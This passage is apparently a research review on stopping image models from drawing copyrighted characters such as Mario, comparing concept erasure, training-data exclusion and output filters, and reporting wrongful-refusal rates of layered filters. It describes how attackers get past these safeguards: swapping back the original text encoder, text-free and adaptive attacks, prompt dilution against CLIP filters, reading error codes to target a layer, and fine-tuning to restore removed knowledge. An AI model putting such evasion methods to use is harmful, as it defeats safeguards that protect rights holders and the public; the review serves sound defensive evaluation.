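The completion result also doesn't show that the concept has been removed. HiRM leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the network must still be able to draw a church. It fails to finish one because the edited encoder sends it misleading text embeddings. Someone who has downloaded the model can put the original encoder back, since the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public. The same is true of S-GRACE and the usual form of AdvUnlearn. Lee and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both present their encoders' portability between models as an advantage, but the original encoder is just as portable. This doesn't matter for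 a hosted service, because users can't replace the encoder.

Xiang and colleagues similarly object that defences built around text may leave the model able to generate the target from a suitable latent. Their text-free attack, TINA+, recovered Van Gogh's style in 68% of attempts on AdvUnlearn, almost as often as on the original model, although the text searches had nearly all failed. One would expect this if the edit is mostly in the text encoder.

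Their own method, VisualErase, trains on pairs of pictures instead. If *z* is the latent of a Van Gogh, *z*′ that of the realistic version that an editing program made from it, and *z*t = *α*t*z* + *σ*t*ε* the noisy version of the first, the network learns to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{redirect}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z'}{\sigma_t}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}(z-z')$$

The right-hand side is the real noise plus the difference between the two pictures, so the network learns to treat whatever makes the picture a Van Gogh as noise to remove. VisualErase trains the model's predictions both with the caption and with an empty prompt. It also trains the model to treat the edited pictures as the original model would.

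VisualErase was trained without any of the attacks used to test it, which makes its results more informative than those of a method trained against them. For Van Gogh, none of seven attacks succeeded. The FID was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model and 15.8 for STEREO, and training took 14 minutes, compared with 30 for STEREO. For Taylor Swift, the highest attack success rate was 8%, and Xiang and colleagues say that none of the eight pictures flagged under the three text searches really looked like her.

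To erase Mario this way, a developer would need pictures edited to replace him with an ordinary plumber. The network would learn to remove whatever the edits changed, so the developer would also have to decide whether the plumber keeps the red cap.

### What else gets erased

Erasing one subject can damage others for a fairly simple reason. Suppose that an edit adds a fixed matrix Δ*W* to a cross-attention layer, and that the embeddings *e* of another subject scatter evenly around an average *μ* with variance *v* in each direction. The expected size of the change to that subject is then

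$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W e\rVert^2=v\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2+\lVert\Delta W\mu\rVert^2$$

This is a one-cluster version of a theorem by Lee and colleagues. A developer can choose Δ*W* to make the second term zero, but the first term grows with the size of the edit. Adversarial erasure has to cover more inputs, so it will often need a larger edit. The theorem assumes that embeddings vary in every direction. If they vary in only some, an edit could avoid those directions, as it did in the worked example, where all the inputs were at right angles to each other.

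To avoid this problem, CPE adds a gate that applies the edit only when the prompt seems to contain the target. The gate has to process several words together, because "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray" share a first name and the developer may want to erase only one of them. The gate is in effect a text filter inside the model, and anyone with the weights can delete it.

In tests, erasing one concept often does large damage to others. Lee, Kim and Hwang used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, to check how often a classifier still recognised the other objects after one had been erased. The rate was 39% for UCE, 56% for ESD and 98% for HiRM. HiRM did worse with several targets. When they averaged separate edits for six styles, recognition of the other styles fell to 66%, which is discouraging for a provider with a long list of characters to erase.

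RACE differs from ESD only in its adversarial step, so comparing the two shows the damage that step does. After parachutes were erased, a classifier recognised other objects in 57% of ESD's pictures and 41% of RACE's. For golf balls, the figures were 45% and 35%. Adding a penalty on weight changes to RACE improved image quality a little but let more attacks through. Also erasing the three words closest to the target reduced image quality but let fewer attacks through.

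Chatthee and colleagues focused on concepts closely related to the target. On the newer model Flux, erasing Mickey Mouse with ESD also changed Donald Duck substantially, while UCE failed to erase Mickey. Their method pushes the output for the target's name away from its original direction, but only up to a set limit, and preserves part of its original similarity to a general concept. In their examples, it removed Mickey and preserved Donald.

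That restraint made the method easier to attack. On models with nudity erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 83% of the time against their method and 8% against STEREO. But their method changed pictures for everyday captions far less, scoring 1.4 on a measure of distance from the original model's pictures, compared with 139 for STEREO. There was no standard set of comparable characters, so they did not measure damage to similar characters systematically, and the Donald Duck example doesn't show how often such damage occurs.

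Erasing one concept can also change images of another in unexpected ways. In Lee, Kim and Hwang's examples, using MACE to erase dogs also removed the cat from a picture of a cat and added unrelated details, while UCE kept the cat but changed its pose. A user who asked for a cat would have no way of knowing that the erasure of dogs had caused these changes.

The opposite error is failing to erase concepts closely related to the target. Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD and compared the model's predictions before and after for four related words. The prediction for "naked" changed considerably, but the other three changed little. A developer erasing a character would have the same difficulty with nicknames, costumes and versions from different games. Too narrow an edit misses some of these, but broadening it too far may also remove Luigi.

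### How strong is the evidence?

Papers that test the same defence with the same attack can report very different results. The table shows how often UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erasure method | In the S-GRACE paper | In the AEGIS paper | In the VisualErase paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 36% | 36% | 32% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 38% | 2% |
| STEREO | 0% | 30% | 0% |
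| The paper's own method | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network to make the comparison fair. This probably explains AdvUnlearn's poor score, but it doesn't explain STEREO's, since STEREO changes that network anyway. In the AEGIS results for Van Gogh, three methods also have exactly the same rates as three others on two different attacks, which looks like a copying error. AEGIS may well be an improvement, but the size of its lead over earlier defences is uncertain.

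Nearly all the experiments use old models. AEGIS did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.4, with the attack's success rate rising from 12% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 6% to 16% for churches. HiRM's edited text encoder also worked less well on Flux than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded at most about 2% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 38% to 44% of the time on Flux, where they had succeeded 87% to 88% of the time without the edit. Flux has a second text encoder that HiRM doesn't change, and some of the prompt's meaning presumably gets through it.

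The attack tests also include almost no characters. Those of S-GRACE, AEGIS, HiRM and VisualErase cover objects, styles, nudity and a celebrity. Chatthee and colleagues erased characters but did not attack the resulting models. It is therefore unclear how well any of these results apply to Mario.

The attacks were also only partly adaptive. UnlearnDiffAtk and Prompting4Debugging adjust to each erased model, but neither was designed to defeat these particular defences. UnlearnDiffAtk minimises much the same prediction error as the inner searches of RACE and S-GRACE, so it tests those methods on attacks similar to the ones they were trained to resist.

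An adaptive tester would base the attack on how the defence works. Against HiRM or S-GRACE, the tester could bypass the edited encoder. Against VisualErase, the tester could repeat TINA+ with a harmless prompt, because the defence trains the empty prompt that TINA+ normally uses. If a search found no inputs that beat the defence, the tester would also check whether no such inputs exist or the defence had only made them hard to find. Inputs that work on a weaker defence, such as ESD, would be useful starting points.

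A method that resists every attack tested may still fail against an untested one. When Xiang and colleagues tested STEREO on Van Gogh, the text searches never succeeded, but TINA+ did. The tests of each attack are also small. If an attack fails in all 50 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

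## Would leaving the character out of the training data be enough?

Every erasure method starts with a model that has learned to draw Mario, and the attacks are attempts to recover what it learned. If a developer removes Mario from the training data and trains a new model, there should be nothing to recover. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues call this kind of retraining the "gold standard" for removing data. Retraining also addresses the complaint that a model was trained on protected content. Blocking can't, because, as Hoag and colleagues point out, guardrails don't change that fact.

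Retraining is expensive, and a developer who retrains without Mario would have to do it again when another company asks for Sonic to be removed. The developer could save up requests for the next planned model, but the old one would keep drawing Sonic in the meantime, and downloaded copies would do so indefinitely.

### Finding every picture

Mario appears on the web in official artwork, but also in fan art, on lunchboxes and birthday cakes, as a Halloween costume and on posters in the background of family photographs. The easiest filter searches the captions for his name, but captions can be unreliable. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted pictures of celebrities and art styles in LAION and found that the person or style named in a caption appeared in only about 60% of the pictures. They also found 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe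 Newton under that name and 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". A filter that searched only for the first spelling would have missed nearly 99% of the pictures they found, and neither count includes pictures whose captions don't name her.

An image classifier can find pictures of Mario that aren't labelled, but it makes mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 of the 2.3 billion pictures in LAION's English collection show Mario. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would remove about 2.3 million pictures without him, or 23 for every picture that shows him. The developer could easily spare 0.1% of the data, but many of the removed pictures would probably show moustaches, red caps and other plumbers, which the model still has to learn to draw.

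The developer must also decide how much to remove. Removing only the copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man could leave in pictures of people dressed as him, while removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, or the colors red and blue would be far too broad, as Cooper and colleagues note.

Pictures of a character can remain in training data that has been filtered by licence, as happened with the CommonCanvas family of image models. Its developers used only images with Creative Commons licences, about 70 million according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). The collection has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs of him from places such as Disney World. Cooper and colleagues entered the prompt "Mickey Mouse" and got a picture that could be judged substantially similar to him. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the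 Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) got SpongeBob from a CommonCanvas model. They describe him as absent from its training data, but their illustration appears to include an example of him from the dataset, so leftover pictures are the more likely explanation. Both results are single examples, and the developers did not search the data for particular characters.

Material left in the training data also weakens a legal argument for exclusion. Independent creation is a defence to copyright infringement in the United States, so a company might train a model without the plaintiff's work and cite a similar picture from it as evidence of independent creation. Cooper and colleagues reject this reasoning because copies and derivative works may remain in the data and influence the output.

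### How many pictures are enough?

If a filter removes 99% of 100,000 pictures of Mario, 1,000 remain. To test directly whether a model could learn to generate Mario from those, a developer would have to train several models on different numbers of pictures. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a single subject.

To reduce the computation needed, they used existing versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose four groups, each of 400 people or art styles, and generated 1,000 pictures for each person or style. They then measured how closely these resembled the training pictures, sorted the people and styles by number of training pictures, and used a standard algorithm to find where the resemblance first jumped.

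| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

All of these thresholds are well below 1,000. To get below the lowest one, the filter would have to find almost 99.9% of the 100,000 pictures. Obscure characters are easier to exclude. If a character had only 10,000 pictures, the same 99% filter would leave 100, which is below every threshold in the table.

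Like Verma and colleagues' method, the calculation treats all pictures as equally useful for learning, but they found exceptions. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 pictures, only six of which show her alone, and the model imitated her poorly. The pictures that a filter misses are probably crowded too, or small or badly labelled, so a model may learn much less from 1,000 of them than from 1,000 pieces of official artwork. But the model could still learn what Mario looks like from pictures that don't name him, and a description might then be enough to produce him.

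The thresholds also come from faces and art styles in older models. A character who looks much the same in every picture might take fewer examples to learn. And because the thresholds mark a jump in average resemblance, a model below the threshold could still sometimes produce a likeness.

### Assembling a character from parts

A model trained on perfectly filtered data could still draw caps, moustaches and overalls. Image models routinely combine things that never appeared together in their training data, so a user could try to build Mario from a detailed description. The experiments by He and colleagues don't show how well this would work, because their models had almost certainly trained on the characters. "Videogame" and "plumber" produced Mario because the model associated those words with him. A model trained without him would lack that association, so the user would have to specify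 each feature.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A model can produce a number that was deleted from its data, because it has learned about other phone numbers and about digits in general. A short string of digits specifies a phone number completely, but a description of a face leaves many details open. Suppose that a character's design consists of 20 independent choices, such as the shape of the nose, each with four equally likely options. A description that settles 15 of them leaves 4⁵ = 1,024 possible designs. A single picture is very unlikely to match the character exactly, but the chance of at least one match in 1,000 pictures is

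$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000}\approx 62\%$$

A user who knows what Mario looks like could pick out the match, or add missing details to the description after each attempt.

Real characters are harder to reconstruct than this. Their most distinctive features are often ones a model would rarely produce by default, and proportions and drawing style are hard to describe. Older text encoders also cut off long descriptions. A description of Mario would probably produce a man dressed like him, which some policies would allow. Simpler characters are easier to reconstruct, since "a yellow disc with a wedge-shaped mouth" is almost a complete description of Pac-Man.

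There also seem to be limits to what a model can assemble. Pham and colleagues' searches for embeddings worked less well for subjects that a model hadn't seen, such as a handwritten digit missing from its training data, even though an optimised embedding can express more than a written description.

### Learning a style from a few paintings

Leaving something out of the training data doesn't stop users from adding it later. In *Opt-In Art* (first titled *Art-Free Generative Models*), Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested how much art a model needs to have seen before it can learn an artist's style. From a collection of photographs, they removed those whose captions contained art-related words, then those that an image-and-text model rated as similar to such words. They trained an image model from scratch on the remaining 9.1 million pictures and used a text encoder trained only on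 text, because the usual one had learned from pictures of art.

The filter missed many pictures containing art. When the researchers inspected 10,000 pictures by hand, they found art in 315 before filtering and 72 afterwards. At that rate, about 66,000 pictures with art remained, though most of the art they found seems to have been sculptures, logos and installations.

Ren and colleagues then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings. The loss was

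$$L=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta,\theta'}(z_t,t,c^*)\rVert^2+w\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta,\theta'}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

where *θ*′ stands for the LoRA weights, *c* describes what the painting shows, and *c** adds a phrase that stands for the artist's style. The first term teaches the model to draw the painting when the prompt includes that phrase. The second keeps its predictions unchanged when the phrase is absent, and *w* was 50.

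Forty-two people looked at three works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures better matched the style. They preferred the adapted model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 76.2% of comparisons, but the comparison was uneven because Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name. When it received the same kind of LoRA, the two models did about equally well. Participants preferred the adapted model in only 31.5% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion using StyleAligned, a method that transfers a style without further training. StyleAligned did much worse on the model trained without art, so earlier training on art still helps some methods.

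Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style. The same probably applies to Mario in an open model, since people can already use DreamBooth to teach a model a new subject from a small set of pictures. Filtering him out of the training data would still stop people who only write prompts, provided the filter worked.

### Missing knowledge in a language model

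Exclusion lasted much longer in *Deep Ignorance*, a language-model experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured this with exam questions on a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous material. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, which suggests the strict filter discarded a lot of harmless text.

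The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The filtered models scored near chance on the harder form of the test, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. They were not noticeably worse on unrelated subjects. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards added after training typically failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, whereas harmless training had made image models produce erased celebrities and objects again.

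Ten thousand steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good training text would be harder, since the dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000. Twenty paintings are much easier to find. As with a painting style, a few pictures of Mario contain most of what a model needs to draw him, whereas a technical field consists of many separate facts.

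The filtered models also did well when the prompt contained the missing information. In this open-book test, the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer before each of 1,000 questions. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, prevented the models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the open-book test together.

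These were small models that hadn't been trained as chatbots, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, because precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents. Mario's name and exact appearance are this kind of precise knowledge, but caps and moustaches like his also appear in many pictures without him.

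### Uploading the character

An image model that has never seen Mario in training can still reproduce him from an uploaded picture. Many services let users edit an image or turn it into a video, and their models are supposed to preserve what the picture shows. Such a model can put Mario on a beach just as it would the user's own dog. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (Chowdhury and Tonmoy, 2026) distinguishes between copying from a reference image and reproducing something memorised in training. Chowdhury and Tonmoy made 250 videos from pictures of 50 copyrighted subjects, but they used them to test a detector and didn't measure how often video models reproduce an uploaded character.

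Tests of other harmful content suggest that services check uploads less carefully than text. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine editing instructions. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of the requests with unsafe instructions, and OpenAI's image model blocked 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request to improve the picture's quality, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. Those figures overstate how often the unsafe picture caused the block, because the services also blocked 10.6% and 6.8% of neutral edits to safe pictures.

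Both services responded most strongly to sexual pictures, probably because good detectors for them already exist. Yang and colleagues had no category for fictional characters, so a service might do better or worse with Mario.

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included copyright and trademarks among the ten categories in its test of five image-to-video models, most of which date from 2024. Each model received a starting picture and a prompt, and GPT-4o rated how unsafe the resulting video was. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average score across all categories, at 17.1, compared with 44.5 for the worst model. For copyright and trademarks, however, all five scored between 28.8 and 33.7, so the commercial services' guardrails seem to have made little difference there. Each category had only about 40 examples, and the copyright example shown in the paper is a company logo.

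VN.ai's test of MiniMax H3 with existing images is closer to the case where a user uploads a picture of Mario. Blocking such uploads requires a detector, so a company that removed every picture of Mario from its training data might have to keep those pictures to build the detector.

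## Do filters around the model work better than changes inside it?

A detector that can recognise Mario in an uploaded picture can also check the pictures a model generates. A service can then withhold every picture in which the detector finds him, whether the user typed his name, misspelled it or described him in Portuguese, because the detector examines only the picture. Recognising one character is also a narrower task than finding every input that leads to him, and a developer can add a character to the filter without retraining the model.

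Filters can also act earlier. A prompt classifier examines the request before generation and, unlike a blocklist, can learn to flag descriptions of prohibited content that avoid the blocked words. A newer kind of guardrail checks the model's internal values during generation, such as the text embedding or a partly denoised latent.

The large services check both inputs and outputs. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses classifiers that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, then a second model that monitors inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5, this monitor checks all text and image input, then the final picture before the user sees it. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* also describes checks on output frames and audio transcripts. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes filters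 for prompts and for uploaded or generated images. Customers can choose how strict some of these filters are.

### The first Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion came with an image filter when Stability AI released it to the public in August 2022, but without documentation for the filter. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its design from the source code. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. If *x* is the embedding of the finished picture and *c*i the text embedding of a forbidden concept, the filter blacks out the picture when

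$$\cos(x,c_i)>\Gamma_i\quad\text{for any of 17 concepts}$$

where each concept has its own threshold *Γ*i. Three more concepts, all of them depictions of children, made the filter stricter by lowering the other thresholds.

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues encoded a long list of candidate words and looked for matches, recovering 15 of the words exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the filter did not block violence and would not have blocked Mario either. A company that built a product on the model had no easy way to discover these gaps. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language.

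The filter also missed some of the content it was meant to catch. CLIP summarises the whole picture in one embedding, so a forbidden object that is only part of a busy scene has less influence on the result. A detailed prompt can exploit this, which Rando and colleagues call prompt dilution, and one such prompt got past the filter about half the time. As a rough illustration, suppose Mario and the background contribute perpendicular vectors to a picture's embedding. If they contribute equally, the cosine between the embedding and Mario's direction is 0.71, but if the background contributes three times as much, it falls to 0.32. A filter of this design built to block characters would probably miss a small Mario on a poster in a crowded street. Rando and colleagues suggest checking each part of the picture separately.

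The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead, or just said "a man" or "a woman".

### Comparing a picture with two descriptions

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, kept CLIP but changed the question. Their filter compares the picture with two pieces of text, one for the target and one for an acceptable alternative, such as "R2D2" and "robot". With *u* and *a* as the embeddings of the two texts, the filter's confidence that the picture shows the target is

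$$g(x)=\frac{e^{\kappa\cos(x,u)}}{e^{\kappa\cos(x,u)}+e^{\kappa\cos(x,a)}},\qquad \kappa=100$$

The confidence depends only on the difference between the two cosines. If the cosine with "R2D2" is larger by 0.05, the confidence is 99%. If a busy background shrinks both cosines to a third of their size, the difference falls to 0.017 and the confidence to 84%, still well above one half. A fixed threshold on the "R2D2" cosine alone could easily have failed. Das and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to push the two texts' embeddings further apart, which took about nine minutes.

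Das and colleagues tested eleven concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4: nudity, violence, five characters (counting Grumpy Cat) and four celebrities. Under an adapted version of concept inversion, an unmodified copy of CLIP recognised the target in about 4% of the filtered output on average, and violence accounted for nearly all of that. The table covers only the five characters and compares the filter with changes to the weights. PEZ is a text search like Ring-A-Bell, and they adapted both to the defences. Moderator is a version of the task vector method. The last column shows how well pictures generated from everyday captions matched those captions, compared with the original model.

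| Method | Ordinary prompts | PEZ | Ring-A-Bell | Concept inversion | Everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 38% | 36% | 64% | 96% | 82% |
| UCE | 19% | 35% | 37% | 99% | 96% |
| Ablating Concepts | 12% | 40% | 69% | 99% | 93% |
| Moderator | 26% | 27% | 29% | 22% | 52% |
| Espresso | 4% | 9% | 11% | 0.4% | 61% |

This is the most direct comparison between a filter and erasure, and the filter clearly does better against every attack. Its most impressive result, against concept inversion, is the least relevant, because anyone who can use that attack can also remove the filter. The three text attacks, which would also work through a hosted service, succeeded 7% to 9% of the time across all eleven concepts.

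The choice of judge probably also makes Espresso look better than it is. Espresso is a modified CLIP and the judge is an ordinary CLIP, so both may well fail to recognise the same pictures of Mario. The erasure methods did not have this advantage. Das and colleagues also ran SneakyPrompt, an attack designed for filters, but only on four kinds of harmful content. Espresso missed between 14% and 70% of the harmful pictures, depending on the kind, and the figure for characters is unknown.

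Espresso's score of 61% for everyday captions is poor. It was 37% with the filter set for Nemo, so the filter must have been replacing many ordinary pictures. Das and colleagues blame ambiguous names, since Nemo is also Jules Verne's submarine captain. When they changed the text to names such as "Nemo fish" and "Snoopy dog", the scores for those characters rose to between 90% and 98%, raising the average over all eleven concepts from 77% to about 93%. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for Snoopy. The filter has to choose between two texts even when neither fits the picture, as with a kitchen, so a small difference in wording could decide the result. The corrected scores also come from the smaller set of pictures that the researchers used for tuning. They did not test harmless pictures that resemble a target, such as an ordinary beagle, which a character filter is most likely to block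 by mistake.

### What Espresso's certificate covers

Das and colleagues also proved that small changes can't fool the filter. If it flags a picture because *g*(*x*) is above a threshold *Γ*, it will still do so after anyone adds noise *δ* to the picture's embedding, provided that

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+2\,|g(x)-\Gamma|}\right)\lVert x\rVert$$

With a threshold of one half, |*g* − *Γ*| is at most one half, so the guarantee extends at most 1/101 of the embedding's length, however certain the filter is. In the experiments, the guaranteed distance stayed below 0.15, while embeddings had an average length of 17. Acceptable and unacceptable pictures were at least 7 apart. Das and colleagues call the bound loose and expect the filter to be more robust than the bound implies.

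The certificate applies to one picture at a time, and only to pictures that the filter already catches, so it doesn't limit how many Marios the filter misses. It also doesn't cover changes to the prompt, because a small change of wording can produce a completely different picture, with an embedding far outside the certified range.

### Checking before the picture is finished

A filter on finished pictures wastes the computation spent on every picture it blocks, and a refusal leaves the user without a picture. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, Alibaba, September 2026) proposes three components inside the generation process to try to fix both problems. The first is a small classifier that reads the prompt's embeddings, which the image model has to compute anyway. If the classifier finds a forbidden character, the second component edits the prompt's embeddings, so the system doesn't have to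 refuse. It takes the embeddings of the words that seem responsible and removes the part that lies in the direction of the character's name in English and Chinese.

The third component checks the picture partway through. The five models in the test use flow matching. If *v* is the velocity that the network predicts and *t* runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished), the program can estimate the final latent at any step by continuing in a straight line:

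$$\hat z=z_t+(1-t)\,v$$

A classifier examines this estimate at or slightly before the halfway point of denoising and stops generation if it finds forbidden content. It was nearly as accurate as a classifier for finished pictures (its average F1 score was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower), and stopping early saved 50% to 56% of the denoising steps.

Wang and colleagues wrote 10,000 test prompts covering pornography, gore and five forbidden characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob. The permitted prompts included lookalikes of the forbidden characters, companions such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star, and other characters such as Luffy.

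| | No guardrail | Separate prompt and image classifiers | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a safe outcome | 44–57% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked or altered | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

A blocked request counts as safe here, and the figures combine all three kinds of content. Filters that read the model's internal state caught only slightly more harmful requests than separate classifiers did. The larger gain was that they blocked fewer harmless requests. On most models, though, the separate classifiers also refused prompts at lower levels of risk, so their settings may explain part of the gap.

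The edit to the embeddings was much weaker alone, making only 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the model. InGuard never refuses a prompt merely for naming a character, so it relies heavily on the check of the latent to keep characters out of its pictures.

The prompt classifier told permitted and forbidden characters apart well, choosing the correct label out of eight for over 98% of prompts. But the forbidden prompts mention the characters directly, so this mostly tests name recognition. One of the permitted lookalikes, "a round blue robot animal without ears", is a fair description of Doraemon and the kind of prompt He and colleagues would have used to evoke him. Wang and colleagues found that, without any guardrail, the models drew a forbidden character for at most 0.07% of the prompts that didn't request one, but their strict judge did not count a character with the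 wrong hairstyle or missing headwear. They give no separate figure for how often the complete system blocked or altered lookalikes, and they leave adversarial rewording to future work.

### Adding layers

A service can put a filter around a model that already rarely draws Mario. If the model draws him in 5% of cases and the filter misses 4% of those pictures, the share that reaches users is

$$P(\text{drawn})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{drawn})=0.05\times0.04=0.002$$

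or 0.2%, which is one picture in 500. This is a big improvement on either layer alone, but the second factor has to be the miss rate for the pictures that this particular model draws. A developer who measured the 4% on clear pictures of Mario from the original model would be assuming that the two layers fail independently.

They may not, even when nobody is attacking. The Marios that an erased model still draws are likely to be small, distorted or missing the cap, which makes them harder for a filter to recognise. The filter and the model may also share parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP, and Das and colleagues chose CLIP for their filter partly because it encodes similar information to the image model. This similarity helps the filter recognise what the model draws, but may also give both the same blind spots.

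An attacker makes the dependence much worse, because he looks for one prompt that defeats both layers. If he finds a crowded scene in which the model draws Mario 80% of the time and the filter misses half of the results, 40% of his attempts would succeed, which is 200 times the rate calculated by multiplication. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini images lists different error codes for blocked prompts and blocked pictures. Honest customers can use these codes to find out what went wrong, but an attacker could also use them to work out which layer to target next.

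Even if the layers are independent, someone with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of getting Mario at least once in 350 attempts. However, a hosted service can count a customer's blocked requests and suspend the account.

### What filters cost

Extra layers miss fewer violations but block more harmless requests. Three independent checks that each block 3% of harmless requests would together block almost 9%. OpenAI tested image generation in GPT-4o in 2025 using prompts from outside testers. With filters on prompts and pictures, 4.5% of the results broke the rules, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

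A filter can also correctly recognize a character but block someone who is allowed to use it. A licensed image of Mario looks the same as an unlicensed one, and a parody has to resemble its target. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a company says it couldn't make videos of an artist with whom it had signed a licence. A service could exempt customers who prove they have permission, but then it would have to check contracts as well as pictures.

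A graded score avoids some of these blunt decisions. *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a tool from the startup CopySight that scores finished pictures and videos for their resemblance to protected works, so that a studio can decide what to do. Cheng tried it on a Gemini picture that closely resembled the Mandalorian, a *Star Wars* character. Someone still has to choose the limit, and a service that generates millions of pictures can't ask a person about each one.

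Less famous characters are harder to protect this way. Espresso needs text that CLIP already associates with the character, and CLIP may never have learned the name of a figure from a small publisher's picture book. The publisher would have to supply pictures, and the service would have to build a detector from them.

Delay is a smaller problem. Das and colleagues measured an increase of about 0.01% in the time to generate a picture. A large model that reasons about each picture, such as OpenAI's monitor, presumably takes longer.

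### Who can switch the filter off

Users of an open model can leave out any of these filters, however accurate it is, just as they can leave out a blocklist. The Stable Diffusion filter was a separate step in public code, Espresso only examines the output, and InGuard leaves the image model's weights unchanged.

For a hosted service, the evidence favours checking the picture over relying on erasure alone. For an open model, erasure is the better choice because users can't simply leave out a change to the weights, as they can with a filter. This is despite the erasure methods ESD and UCE doing much worse than the filter Espresso in Das and colleagues' tests.

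## Do refusals in language models fail in the same ways?

Developers try to make chatbots refuse to explain how to make weapons, much as image services try to block pictures of Mario. The class of outputs that a chatbot should refuse to produce is hard to define, so the text experiment most like a ban on one character prohibited stories in which somebody gets hurt, a rule that almost anyone can check.

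### Stories without injuries

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested how close adversarial training could bring a system to never failing. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing any physical injury. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction proposed sentences and was free to write injuries. A classifier with 304 million weights estimated the probability that each sentence contained an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold.

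The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, about a tenth of which contained injuries. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors wrote snippets that contained injuries but that the classifier passed as safe, and then GPT-3 paraphrased their examples. For the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples.

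Ziegler and colleagues could set a very strict threshold because the story model could replace any rejected sentence. The system discarded a sentence if the classifier gave it a chance of about 0.2% or more of containing an injury. This rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but people judged the filtered stories to be about as good as the unfiltered ones. An image service could likewise generate a replacement picture, though this would help less with a request that leaves few ways to avoid the character.

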